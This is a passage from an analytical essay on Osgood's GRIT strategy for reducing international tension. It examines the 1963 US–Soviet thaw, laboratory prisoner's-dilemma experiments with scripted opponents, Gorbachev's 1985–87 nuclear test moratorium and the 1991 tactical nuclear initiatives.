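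Other versions of the criteria give a similar result. In his 1962 book, Osgood called for steps that the opponent could not predict. Bunn says that Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, which would have removed some of the surprise, but he does not say how. State Department documents confirm advance consultation for April 1964, but for June 1963 the known letters concern the talks rather than the pledge. Horowitz required that the initiator publicize its step in the opponent's homeland if possible, and that it not demand a reciprocal act. Soviet press coverage fully met the first condition. Kennedy's pledge did not fully meet the second, because "so long as" made it conditional, though the condition was a light one.

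The exchange did not support Osgood's idea that public opinion would force a reluctant government to respond. Soviet citizens could read Kennedy's speech and hear Western stations freely because their government chose to print the speech and stop jamming the broadcasts. Khrushchev was already inclined to respond, so the exchange is not evidence that GRIT works on a government that would rather not.

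### Other reasons for the thaw

Etzioni and Bunn give Kennedy's speech a leading part in the thaw. Clemens and Griffiths, writing soon after the events, traced a longer change in Soviet policy that began before the Cuban missile crisis and took place mainly through private talks. These accounts differ on how much the speech added to a process already under way.

The most familiar alternative explanation for the 1963 thaw is the missile crisis of October 1962. Both leaders had come close to a war that neither wanted, so one would expect them to want a hot line afterward. But the crisis explains the direction of events better than their timing. Clemens and Griffiths found no immediate or dramatic shift in Soviet positions on testing or disarmament after it, and the Soviet move on a partial ban came weeks before it. Moscow's tone did soften that winter, but in March 1963 Soviet media went back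 to questioning Western good faith and continued into May. Fear left over from the crisis cannot by itself explain why relations improved in June after that spring's criticism.

The talks already in progress offer a more serious rival explanation. While Soviet delegates were denouncing the West in Geneva, their government was settling the hot line and exchanging letters about a test ban, a contrast Clemens and Griffiths call a "notable duality". Soviet propaganda may have changed in June simply because Kennedy's announcement of the Moscow talks made this private progress public, so propaganda no longer had to conceal it. On 7 June, before the speech, a Soviet weekly had already drawn attention to support from the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, for a partial ban. However, Clemens and Griffiths date the new restraint in Soviet propaganda from Khrushchev's comments on the speech. They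 also record that he singled the speech out for praise, and he did so again to Harriman six weeks later. But the speech combined the announcement of the talks, the pledge and the change of tone, so outside observers cannot tell which of them he was responding to.

In July, Soviet and Chinese delegations met in Moscow at the same time as the test-ban negotiators, and the Chinese accused Khrushchev of giving in to imperialism. An open break with Beijing would make good relations with Washington more valuable to him, but also riskier, since each agreement confirmed the accusation. Clemens and Griffiths suspected that the harsh public line in Geneva served partly to protect him from critics in his own camp. The quarrel can explain why he wanted the treaty, why he hid his interest in it, and why he grew cooler in October, when he was trying to assemble other Communist parties against the Chinese.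 Because it could lead to either warmth or coolness, it doesn't explain the timing by itself. Although the quarrel is good evidence that he had strong reasons of his own to respond, it doesn't do much to show that the speech made no difference to the date.

American politics limited the exchange more than it prompted it. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate for any treaty, and the demand for inspections that kept underground tests out of the treaty came partly from senators. Soviet commentators followed the debate closely, placing Senator Barry Goldwater and the physicist Edward Teller in the "aggressive circles" that opposed the treaty and counting Kennedy and Rusk among its supporters. The distinction was useful as propaganda, but it may also have reflected a real change in how Soviet officials saw their adversary. In Osgood's terms, they had stopped seeing a single enemy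 and begun to see a government that they could help against its domestic opponents. Khrushchev had already thought this way in December 1962, when he offered inspections to help Kennedy at home, so Kennedy's speech at most encouraged an existing habit.

I weigh these accounts with caution because all the causes were present together, and nobody can test what would have happened in June 1963 without the speech.

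## Laboratory tests of GRIT

From the early 1960s to the early 1990s, psychologists tested Osgood's plan on volunteers in small staged conflicts, which they could repeat as often as they liked. By contrast, nobody can rerun June 1963 without Kennedy's speech. The experimental results favor GRIT more clearly than the diplomatic record does. In most of the comparisons, people cooperated more with an opponent that announced its concessions and kept its word than with one that silently matched their moves. However, the subjects had far less at stake than governments do, since they could lose only points, and a single psychologist, Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University, ran a large share of the experiments.

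### The scripted opponent

Most of the experimenters used a version of one design. A subject plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, often for thirty rounds, and believes that the other player is a person. The experimenter has actually written that player's moves beforehand, or a rule that generates them. For the first ten rounds, the scripted player gives the subject little reason to trust it. It then becomes conciliatory toward some subjects but not others, and the experimenter compares how often the groups cooperate.

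Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, used a script that shows the design well.

| Rounds | Control opponent | GRIT opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates half the time |
| 11–20 | Cooperates half the time | Announces conciliatory moves and makes them, with some retaliation if exploited |
| 21–30 | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |

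The last ten rounds are the most informative because the two scripts are identical by then. If subjects who met the GRIT script still cooperate more, they must be acting on what happened earlier. They also earn less by cooperating. With the payoffs in the earlier table, ten cooperative moves against a player who always cooperates earn 30 points, while ten defections earn 50.

Experimenters scripted one side because, when two real people play each other, many pairs settle into steady cooperation or steady competition, and it is then hard to tell which player caused the pattern. But a script also removes most of what makes GRIT hard for a government, such as pressure from an opposition party and the risk that leaders lose their nerve after several unanswered offers. The experiments measure how a campaign of concessions affects the responder, but do not show whether an initiator could sustain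 one.

Santa Barbara (1972), in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, analyzed games between real players, neither of whom followed a script. The pairs that reached a high level of cooperation had used what the thesis calls a "cautious trust" strategy, which combined signals of cooperation with firmness. This resembles Osgood's combination of concessions and measured responses. But the players who signaled cooperation may have had more agreeable partners to begin with, and only a scripted strategy can rule that out.

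### The first tests

Crow (1963), in *A Study of Strategic Doctrines Using the Inter-Nation Simulation*, examined Osgood's plan very soon after it was published. In the simulation, people act as the leaders of invented countries. They divide resources between arms and the needs of their populations, and they can trade, threaten and form alliances. This resembles international politics much more closely than a table of four payoffs does, but it is poorly suited to isolating a cause. Each run takes many people many hours and produces only one result. If tension falls, the reason may be the doctrine, the participants' personalities or a separate trade deal.

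In 1968 Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published a laboratory study of a two-player game, subtitled "A Test of the Osgood Proposal". At about that time, another group of experimenters used scripted opponents that started out uncooperative and later became cooperative, one of which they called the "reformed sinner". Some of their scripts responded only to what the subject did, and some subjects cooperated so readily that they never saw the strategy they were supposed to face. The experimenters had to exclude those subjects, which biased the sample toward less cooperative people. Lindskold's design avoids most of this problem, because every subject gets the same half-cooperative opening and the GRIT player announces its concessions whether or not the subject has cooperated.

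In 1978 Lindskold published a review in *Psychological Bulletin* that compared Osgood's proposals with the existing research on trust and conciliation, and he judged the research broadly favorable to them. Much of that research was about bargaining or trust in general, whereas his own experiments were meant to test the strategy as Osgood had described it.

### Groups, and the order of moves

Governments make decisions in committees, and earlier research had suggested that groups prefer less conciliatory methods of influence than individuals do. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, therefore tested 32 groups and 32 individuals, each against one of four scripted strategies. The GRIT strategy included a general statement of intentions, announcements of particular choices before they were made, and some retaliation when the subject exploited it. A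 competitive strategy also included announcements, but they were deceptive. The other two strategies had no conciliatory messages. One was tit for tat, and the other was to cooperate half the time regardless of what the subject did. GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three, from both groups and individuals.

Lindskold and Collins concluded that GRIT works as well on groups as on individuals. But if they divided their subjects evenly, they tested each scripted strategy on only eight groups and eight individuals, too few to reveal a moderate difference between the two. The groups also believed they were playing against one person, whereas a cabinet may face another cabinet. In later experiments, groups that played other groups were more competitive than individuals, though less so when the opponent played tit for tat or the two sides moved in turn.

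The usual laboratory game is also unrealistic in a way that favors the initiator, because both players choose at the same moment and take equal risks, whereas a government following GRIT moves first and then waits. In his 1979 experiment, Lindskold had 96 subjects, half of them women, choose before the scripted player, after it, or at the same time. Subjects who chose second could most easily exploit a concession, and in the control condition they cooperated less than the others. Cooperation rose against the GRIT script in all three arrangements.

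This may be the most useful result in the series for Osgood's purposes. A subject who moves second already knows the opponent's choice for that round, so fear of getting the worst payoff cannot explain a defection. Only the temptation to take the 5 is left. GRIT reduced defection even here, which suggests that it does more than calm people down. It seems to make them less willing to take advantage of someone who has been honest with them, or more worried about the consequences in later rounds.

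In 1980, Lindskold and a colleague made relative power a variable in a study of conciliatory strategies. A matrix game can represent power only crudely, by letting one player do more damage than the other. In a real rivalry, power also changes what a concession means. If a strong country withdraws troops, it probably had a choice, while observers may think that a weak country had none. A subject in a thirty-round game also cannot conquer the opponent, so no experiment of this kind tests Osgood's first two rules, on keeping the means of retaliation and enough conventional force.

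### When the opponent stops hitting back

Osgood's plan includes a measured response to hostile acts, which people who dislike the plan tend to overlook. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, studied what level of retaliation best prepares an opponent for a later concession. Sixty women played a modified prisoner's dilemma. At first each subject threatened a scripted opponent with a ten-point loss if it did not cooperate. When she imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. Then the roles changed, and the opponent began sending promises of cooperation, all of which it kept.

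Women whose penalties had met with equal retaliation, a loss of 10 points, cooperated more in the first block of promises than women who had lost 5 points or 20. An opponent who retaliates equally is apparently more believable when it later offers peace than one who overreacts or makes a token response. But the opponent that had not retaliated at all was not significantly less effective than the one that retaliated equally, and both did better than the one that took 5 points. This odd pattern is more likely due to the small sample than to complete restraint looking principled and half-hearted retaliation looking weak. With about fifteen women in each condition, the experiment would reliably detect only a very large difference, so the lack of a significant difference between 0 and 10 means little.

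The advantage of equal retaliation did not last. Lindskold and colleagues suggested that this was because the opponent never responded with a competitive choice when a subject exploited its promises. Some of the women presumably noticed that they could exploit the promises without retaliation.

His two later experiments also ended with a block of ten rounds in which the opponent always cooperated. In the 1979 experiment, subjects who had faced the GRIT script continued to cooperate more than control subjects in this block, even though the opponent no longer punished defection. In the 1978 experiment, the difference between GRIT and the other scripts disappeared toward the end of the block. These findings are compatible, since GRIT subjects could have cooperated more over the ten rounds as a whole but no more than the others in the last few. The difference may have disappeared because subjects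 who had faced the deceitful script gradually came to trust the opponent, or because GRIT subjects began to exploit its cooperation.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how long goodwill lasts without enforcement. Ten rounds is a short time, and in the 1978 study the announcements and the retaliation stopped at the same time, so either could have been sustaining cooperation. The experiments do show that an initiator that stops responding to exploitation cannot count on its earlier good behavior to protect it for long. This is a problem for Osgood's ninth rule, on persisting when the other side does not reciprocate, at least if the rule is read as a promise never to react.

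### GRIT against tit for tat

In the 1978 experiment GRIT did better than tit for tat, but only the GRIT player sent messages. Perhaps tit for tat would have done as well if that player had sent messages too. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, varied strategy and communication independently. Forty men and forty women played a game described to them as an arms race, with six levels of choice instead of two. Their opponent used either GRIT or tit for tat, and either communicated or kept silent.

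GRIT drew out more cooperation than tit for tat, and GRIT with communication did better than the other three combinations of strategy and communication. Subjects also deceived the GRIT player less when there was communication. These results suggest that the strategy and the explanation work best together, because an unexplained concession is easy to misread and explaining a tit-for-tat move gives the other side little to respond to.

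But subjects also took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player, and Betz thought that the strategy might need to change to prevent this. The payoffs in the earlier table show why exploitation is hard to avoid. If the initiator answers each betrayal with a single defection and then goes back to cooperating, an opponent who always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5, then 1. That averages 3 points a round, the same as for steady cooperation. If the initiator leaves even a few betrayals unanswered, constant defection scores higher than cooperation. Against tit for tat, the same opponent gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that. GRIT therefore relies on the responder caring about something besides the score, and in these experiments most subjects evidently did, at least for a while.

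Betz's two results together also mean that a strategy can get more cooperation without earning more points. In an invented example, an initiator who always cooperates and persuades its opponent to cooperate 70 percent of the time earns 2.1 points a round. A player who matches its opponent, and whose opponent cooperates only 60 percent of the time but in long runs, earns about 2.2. An experimenter who counts the subject's cooperative choices may therefore favor the strategy that earned fewer points. Osgood would say that the points are not the goal, since the initiator wants to end the hostility and is willing to lose some points to do so, but a defense minister will want to know how large the loss would be.

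In a later experiment, 120 subjects played the same kind of six-choice game against an opponent that used either standard GRIT or a mixture of GRIT and tit for tat, with varying amounts of communication. The mixture had no advantage. Standard GRIT already includes some retaliation, so this result does not show that retaliation is useless. It suggests that matching every defection by the other side adds little when the initiator already explains its actions and occasionally retaliates.

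Before Betz's experiment, Patchen (1987) had reached a more moderate position in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, a review of laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. He concluded that the laboratory and international studies both showed that a general policy of reciprocity works well if the party using it also makes unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. Concessions have a smaller role here than Osgood gave them. They start cooperation between deadlocked parties, and ordinary reciprocity then sustains it. Similarly, in the twenty-round example, two cooperative moves in a row were enough to restore cooperation between a pair of tit-for-tat players. GRIT's laboratory advantage over tit for tat may be largest in such deadlocks, since the scripted opponent in the first ten rounds had left many subjects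 reluctant to cooperate first.

The experiments are less informative about unconditional cooperation. Lindskold's designs come closest to it in the final block, where the opponent cooperates whatever the subject does, and in the 1976 experiment with its unpunished promises. In both cases the opponent had already retaliated or played competitively, so the subjects knew that it could. An opponent that had been harmless from the start might have fared worse.

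### What the announcement contributes

The GRIT scripts combined most of Osgood's rules on announcing and carrying out steps, so a good result for the whole package doesn't show which rules produced it.

The 1978 comparison of honest and deceitful scripts gives some support to carrying out announced moves on schedule. Both announced their moves, but GRIT, the honest script, did better than the script that used announcements to trick people. This rules out the idea that friendly talk is enough by itself, and it fits Osgood's view that words help only if the initiator's actions match them.

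In 1981 Lindskold tested the wording of offers by comparing GRIT notes with notes that made cooperation conditional on the subject's own choice ("if you" notes) and with no notes. Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests was also conditional. A conditional promise protects the party that makes it, but the responder learns from it that nothing will happen until the responder has moved, which is how the deadlock began.

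In 1986 Lindskold and his colleagues varied the parts of the message to find which were essential, but found only weak effects. This weakens the case for following Osgood's communication rules strictly. It need not mean that communication is unimportant, because Betz later found that GRIT did best when the opponent communicated. The parts of the message may substitute for each other. If a player says "I will cooperate in the next round" and then does so several times, the subject will soon work out the general policy without a formal declaration. Similarly, a general declaration followed by cooperative moves makes specific announcements less necessary. Removing one part at a time would then have little effect, even if the message as a whole matters a good deal.

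A matrix game also cannot show the full use of an announcement, because the subjects saw every move clearly and immediately. If a government quietly withdraws a regiment, the move may go unnoticed, or foreign intelligence analysts may take it for a routine rotation. Outside the laboratory, an announcement also makes the step visible, so the weak effects found in 1986 probably understate its value there.

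### Small steps, costly steps

The graduated part of GRIT has had the least testing because players in the standard game can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot make a small concession. Betz's game had six choices, which allowed steps of different sizes, but he compared whole strategies and did not isolate the effect of starting small.

Bonoma and Tedeschi (1974), in *The relative efficacies of escalation and deescalation for compliance-gaining in two-party conflicts*, compared gradual with sudden change, though in a game about threats. A scripted player, which they called a "robot", occasionally threatened subjects with punishment. The punishments grew in one experiment and shrank in the other, either all at once, regardless of what the subject did, or gradually and in response to the subject's behavior. Sudden de-escalation was not significantly less effective than gradual de-escalation,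 so the result does not support the view that the gradual pace is essential. Escalation was far better than de-escalation at making subjects comply.

That result does not refute Osgood, because complying with a threat is different from cooperating. A subject who gives way because the punishments keep growing has learned to avoid punishment. Osgood wanted the responder to change its mind about the initiator, which Bonoma and Tedeschi did not set out to measure. They concluded that de-escalation is a significant but limited alternative to escalation. Their failure to find a difference between sudden and gradual de-escalation deserves more weight, because they varied pace directly.

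Osgood's original condition that a step should disadvantage the initiator has better support than the requirement that steps grow gradually. In *Concession-Making and Conflict Resolution*, Komorita (1973) had pairs of male undergraduates each play a scripted opponent while believing they were playing each other. He varied how long the competitive stalemate lasted before the opponent made conciliatory moves, and how much the opponent lost by making them. His results suggested that conciliatory acts that disadvantage the initiator may help convey cooperative intent and so make mutual cooperation easier to reach. Osgood's 1983 rules drop this condition, so a government that follows them will be safer but may be less convincing.

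Komorita also found that a long stalemate before the concession seemed to work on a competitive person but not on a cooperative one. Presumably the competitive person learns from the stalemate that exploitation will not work, whereas the cooperative person mostly learns that the opponent is nasty. An initiator that does not know which kind of opponent it faces will not know how long to hold firm before making a concession. Lindskold studied cooperative and competitive subjects again in a 1983 experiment. The distinction matters to GRIT because the governments it is meant for are unlikely to be cooperative.

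*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), the best modern test of graduated stakes, is a laboratory experiment based on a mathematical model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, not on the GRIT script. Each player is either friendly or hostile and knows only its own type. A friendly player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while a hostile player prefers to exploit. They play two rounds, and the first can be worth more or less than the second. If the first round is worth too little, a hostile player will cooperate in it to set up a betrayal in the second. If it is worth too much, a friendly player will not risk cooperating. In between, only friendly players cooperate in the first round, so they can recognize each other.

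Kydd proved that a suitable middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with a set of payoffs, from which the range can be calculated. If each player sees one chance in four that the other is friendly, the first round must be worth between half as much as the second and the same amount. If each sees one chance in ten, the first round must be worth between a fifth and a quarter as much. A distrustful initiator must therefore start smaller, as Osgood advised, but also choose the size more exactly.

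The experiment confirmed the direction of these effects. Friendly players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. However, they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and even the most credible signals left them in considerable doubt about each other. Low initial trust also substantially reduced cooperation between friendly players, although in theory smaller first-round stakes should have made up for it. For GRIT, this means that starting with steps of the right size helps, but it helps least where people distrust each other most, which is where Osgood wanted to use it.

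### Trust when interests clash

GRIT's rules all rest on the idea that a concession changes what the responder expects the initiator to do, and that a responder who expects cooperation becomes more willing to cooperate. Few GRIT experiments tested the second part of this idea separately. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) provides a check on it from outside the GRIT literature. The paper combined 212 effect sizes on the connection between trust and cooperation in social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments date from 1960 to 2011 and come from 28 countries.

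People's expectations about their partner were closely related to their own behavior, with an average correlation of .58 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Their general tendency to trust others was much more weakly related to cooperation. This is encouraging for Osgood's strategy, because an initiator can do little about the responder's character but can try to change its expectations.

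Balliet and Van Lange also found that trust was more strongly linked to cooperation when the players' interests conflicted more sharply. For the prisoner's dilemma, they measured conflict as the payoff for mutual cooperation minus the payoff for mutual defection, divided by the payoff for exploiting the other player minus the payoff for being exploited. Lower values mean sharper conflict. The game in the earlier table has a value of (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.4, slightly below the average of 0.45 in their sample. A step that succeeds in changing the responder's expectations should therefore have more effect between bitter rivals than between parties with a minor disagreement.

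Other parts of the analysis are less encouraging for relations between states. The connection was weaker in games between groups than in games between individuals. That casts some doubt on Lindskold and Collins's finding that GRIT worked equally well with groups, though only 20 of the effect sizes came from games between groups. The analysis also left out games in which one player moves first and has to trust the other to reciprocate, as the initiator does in GRIT.

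The correlation between expectations and cooperation also does not show which one influences the other. Researchers measured expectations after people had made their choice for 75 of the effect sizes, and before it for only 38. Someone who has just defected has a motive to say that the partner was going to defect anyway. If expectations are partly excuses, a concession that disproves them may lead the responder to find a new excuse instead of cooperating. The experiments with scripted opponents are stronger on this point because the experimenter changed the opponent's behavior first and then observed how subjects responded.

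### From thirty rounds to thirty years

Lindskold's experiments are consistent enough that the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. There is less independent support than the number of publications suggests. Komorita worked independently but studied concessions in general, not the complete strategy. Betz, whose experiment is the best comparison with tit for tat, was at Kent State University in 1991 but had published with Lindskold in 1986. Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiments with the larger samples that psychologists now expect. Yoder and Haynes, whose work is the most similar in aim, found weaker effects than their theory predicted.

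The studies are hard to combine because their samples differed. The subjects in the 1976 experiment were all women and Komorita's were all men, and in 1978 Lindskold and Collins found that women cooperated more than men. A difference in results between two of these studies could come from the script, the subjects or both.

The more familiar criticism of these experiments, and a fair one, is that the stakes are low. A subject who trusts a friendly note risks only a few points, and may do so out of curiosity, boredom or a suspicion that the experimenter wants cooperation, whereas an official who trusts the same note risks a career and perhaps a war. Low stakes probably make people more generous toward a conciliatory opponent, which would exaggerate GRIT's success. They might also make people more careless about exploiting one, since betraying a stranger for points does little harm, and this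 would make GRIT look worse than it is. The direction of the error is therefore not obvious.

The hostility in these games was also brief. Ten rounds against an opponent that cooperates half the time is a poor model of fifteen years of Cold War, and the opponent had no ideology or record of broken agreements. Yoder and Haynes's results on initial trust suggest that these differences matter a good deal, as does Komorita's finding that the length of a stalemate changes the effect of a concession. Even Komorita's longest stalemate fitted into one session.

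Finally, the rules of the game required every subject to cooperate or compete, to some degree, in each round. A subject who had just received a concession could not put it aside and wait for the next one, as governments often do. A government can call an offer propaganda, refer it to a committee, or say nothing until the initiator loses patience or leaves office.

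## Two nuclear offers: the 1985 test moratorium and the 1991 initiatives

The 1963 exchange never tested Osgood's ninth rule, on persisting when the other side does not reciprocate, but Mikhail Gorbachev's test moratorium came much closer. From August 1985 until February 1987 the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush made a far larger unilateral offer, and Gorbachev matched most of it eight days later. Both cases involved Gorbachev and the same two countries, so comparing them should help show what makes a rival reciprocate.

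### Nineteen months without a test

On 10 June 1985, three months after taking power, Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop all nuclear explosions. The date was the twenty-second anniversary of Kennedy's speech, perhaps by coincidence. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop on its own. The moratorium would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986, and would last longer if the United States also refrained from testing. On 29 July TASS published the decision and Gorbachev announced it on television.

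The United States went on testing, and under his own terms Gorbachev could have resumed in January 1986. He extended the moratorium instead, and did so again in May 1986, August 1986 and January 1987. His original pledge was conditional, but he kept extending it without American reciprocation, as Osgood recommended. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research study comparing three unilateral initiatives, traces these extensions.

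Gorbachev departed from the plan in other ways. Osgood wanted an initiator to vary its steps, but Gorbachev renewed the same one four times. In January 1986 he also proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, but that could not begin until the other side agreed. The only obvious way for the United States to reciprocate the moratorium was to stop testing too.

Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to observe and measure a nuclear test in Nevada, an idea he had raised at the United Nations the year before. Osgood would have accepted a reply that differed in kind from the moratorium, and the invitation was valuable. But American officials had hurried to send it so that they could present it "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", and the White House announced it on 29 July, shortly before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed it as a distraction. Within two days, each government had made an offer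 and treated the other's as propaganda. The two sides visited each other's test sites in January 1988, almost a year after the moratorium ended.

### Why Washington refused

Some of the distrust came from how the Soviets made the offer. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that telling the public and the other government at the same time was "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". His colleagues dismissed the announcement as a "grandstand call".

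Officials also remembered the moratorium that Khrushchev began in 1958 and abruptly ended three years later. Matlock says many of them were determined not to fall for another one without verification. Reagan himself complained that the Soviet Union had just finished its tests. Some American policymakers believed it had carried out an unusually large number shortly before August, and Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would leave the United States unable to catch up.

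This complaint grew weaker as the months went by. A country that has just completed a series of tests gives up little by pausing for five months, but more by pausing for nineteen. An initiator can therefore make a small concession substantial by continuing it, which is one of the better arguments for Osgood's ninth rule. How much the Soviet Union gave up depends on how much its weapon designers still wanted to test, and they may not have wanted to test much. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Bidgood and Revill cite, counts only one new Soviet strategic programme in the 1980s.

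The United States was at an earlier stage. In 1981 Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber and ordered deployment of the new MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. A halt to testing by both sides would have interrupted an American programme that was well under way and a Soviet one that was nearly finished. According to Nicholas Wheeler, officials in Washington therefore saw the moratorium as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans".

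Some of them also thought that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop a defence against missiles. A paper that Soviet officials prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this view some support. It described how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and on strike systems in space. But the paper was written after the moratorium began, so it does not prove what Gorbachev originally intended, and he may have wanted both calmer relations and a weaker American missile defence. Still, it is hard to tell an initiator with both motives from one with only the selfish motive.

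In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it and its allies relied on them for their security. This conclusion did not depend on Gorbachev's motives, so if Reagan meant it, no proof of Soviet good faith could have brought about an American moratorium. GRIT can do little when the responder would refuse even if it understood the initiator's intentions correctly, as the United States probably would have in 1985.

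### What the persistence achieved

The United States from 1985 to 1987 was a fair test of Osgood's reliance on public opinion, since it had a free press, elections, and allies whose citizens worried about nuclear war. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), judged that the moratorium promoted a peaceful image of the Soviet Union among the American public and US allies, but among only "a few" officials in the Reagan administration, which decided whether US tests would stop.

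Goldstein and Freeman reached this judgment in a study of forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They observed that game theorists, psychologists and statistical researchers had all come to recommend combining cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses, but that critics doubted real governments behave as such theories suppose. Goldstein and Freeman tested this with events data, in which researchers take reports of what one government did to another and score each act from hostile to friendly. They then used statistical models of the scores over time to estimate how much each government's conduct depended on its own past conduct and how much on what the others had just done to it.

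*Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, a later study by Goldstein and colleagues, applied this kind of analysis to twelve pairs of governments. It found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict. This supports Osgood's case because it means states in conflict respond to how others treat them. But a government that returns friendly acts also returns hostile ones, so the finding supports tit for tat at least as well as GRIT. The data are also poorly suited to studying a moratorium, because researchers can score the announcement of a halt to testing as an event, but nobody reports each day that passes without a test.

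Alan Collins, a scholar of international relations, examined Gorbachev's policy as a possible case of Osgood's strategy in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998). In his view, Soviet willingness to keep up the ban despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". By 1987 that suspicion had only begun to ease. Looking back, Collins and others who credit the moratorium cannot easily separate its effect from that of the many other conciliatory steps Gorbachev took.

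American and Soviet experts on nuclear testing met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate on testing in stages. A Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988, and in 1990 the two sides ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think that the moratorium helped to revive the subject. The first meeting took place while it was in force, which supports their view. However, Gorbachev had wanted to end testing, and the result was verification for those two treaties, which Reagan had chosen to pursue in December 1985 when he turned the moratorium down.

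### The troop cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev made a larger concession than the moratorium on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations in New York that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men. He asked for no treaty in exchange. The cut was also in a different field, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, so by then the sequence did resemble a graduated campaign. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, calls it a "perhaps unconscious" use of a GRIT-type strategy. He adds that Gorbachev announced the cuts two years before a draft statement of the new Soviet military doctrine, and so did not wait for his generals to revise their theory.

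Washington responded slowly. Collins thinks the Reagan administration accepted the Soviet concessions without reciprocating because it believed its own toughness had produced them. In early 1989 the new Bush administration was still recommending what it called "status quo plus". This is a problem for an initiator, since a responder who credits pressure for each concession has a reason to keep up the pressure. Collins adds that many Russians came to feel the West had taken their concessions for granted, and that in the 1990s more extreme politicians used this sense of betrayal to push moderates into opposing NATO's expansion and delaying a further arms treaty.

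Collins was replying to Jason Ralph, whose *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) had criticized the 1998 article. Ralph accepted that GRIT had played a role in how the military conflict ended, but pointed out that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. He thought the United States held back because it wanted the Soviet Union to become more liberal and doubted that Gorbachev would stay in office. That doubt was sensible, since a concession is some evidence about the leader who makes it but rather little about his successor, and Gorbachev's colleagues did try to remove him in August 1991. Collins answered that the United States had worked with many authoritarian governments, and asked for evidence that officials who feared a successor had much influence on policy.

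Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton think American caution had drawbacks. They argue that the meetings between the American and Soviet leaders sharply reduced each side's sense of threat, but that Cold War preconceptions kept the two governments from making possible cuts in weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017) is about their book on these meetings.

### Bush's offer and the answers to it

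Bush's own unilateral offer took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2016). Bush may therefore have been responding late as much as initiating, just as Kennedy looks less like the initiator in light of Khrushchev's letter of December 1962.

Bush announced his initiatives on television on 27 September 1991 and said that he would carry them out whatever Moscow did. They dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons, such as artillery shells, for use on or near a battlefield. Gorbachev answered on 5 October. Bush announced further cuts, mostly in long-range forces, on 28 January 1992. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, replied the next day. The table of pledges on tactical weapons draws on Bidgood and Revill, on the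 Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, and on a 2018 assessment by Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Eliminate them all | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and mines | Reaffirms Gorbachev's pledge |
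| Ships and attack submarines | Remove them all, dismantle many and store the rest | Remove them all, eliminate some and store the rest | Eliminate a third |
| Air-defence missiles | No pledge | Store the warheads and eliminate some | Eliminate half |
| Aircraft | Cut bombs by about two-thirds, according to Sokov and Potter | Store them all if Washington does the same | Eliminate half, and store the rest if Washington does the same |

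The Arms Control Association says that the American pledges did not cover the bombs in Europe, some of which stayed there. Both leaders also took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled new missiles. Gorbachev took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and stopped nuclear tests for a year. He also promised to go below the limits of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which he and Bush had signed that July.

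In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical warheads overseas. It brought home the ones it had promised to withdraw by the end of 1992, destroyed about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and had fewer than 1,000 tactical warheads in total by the middle of the decade. On the Soviet side, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to send all the tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and all three did. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from their arsenals, deeper reductions than any treaty has achieved.

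### Why Moscow answered

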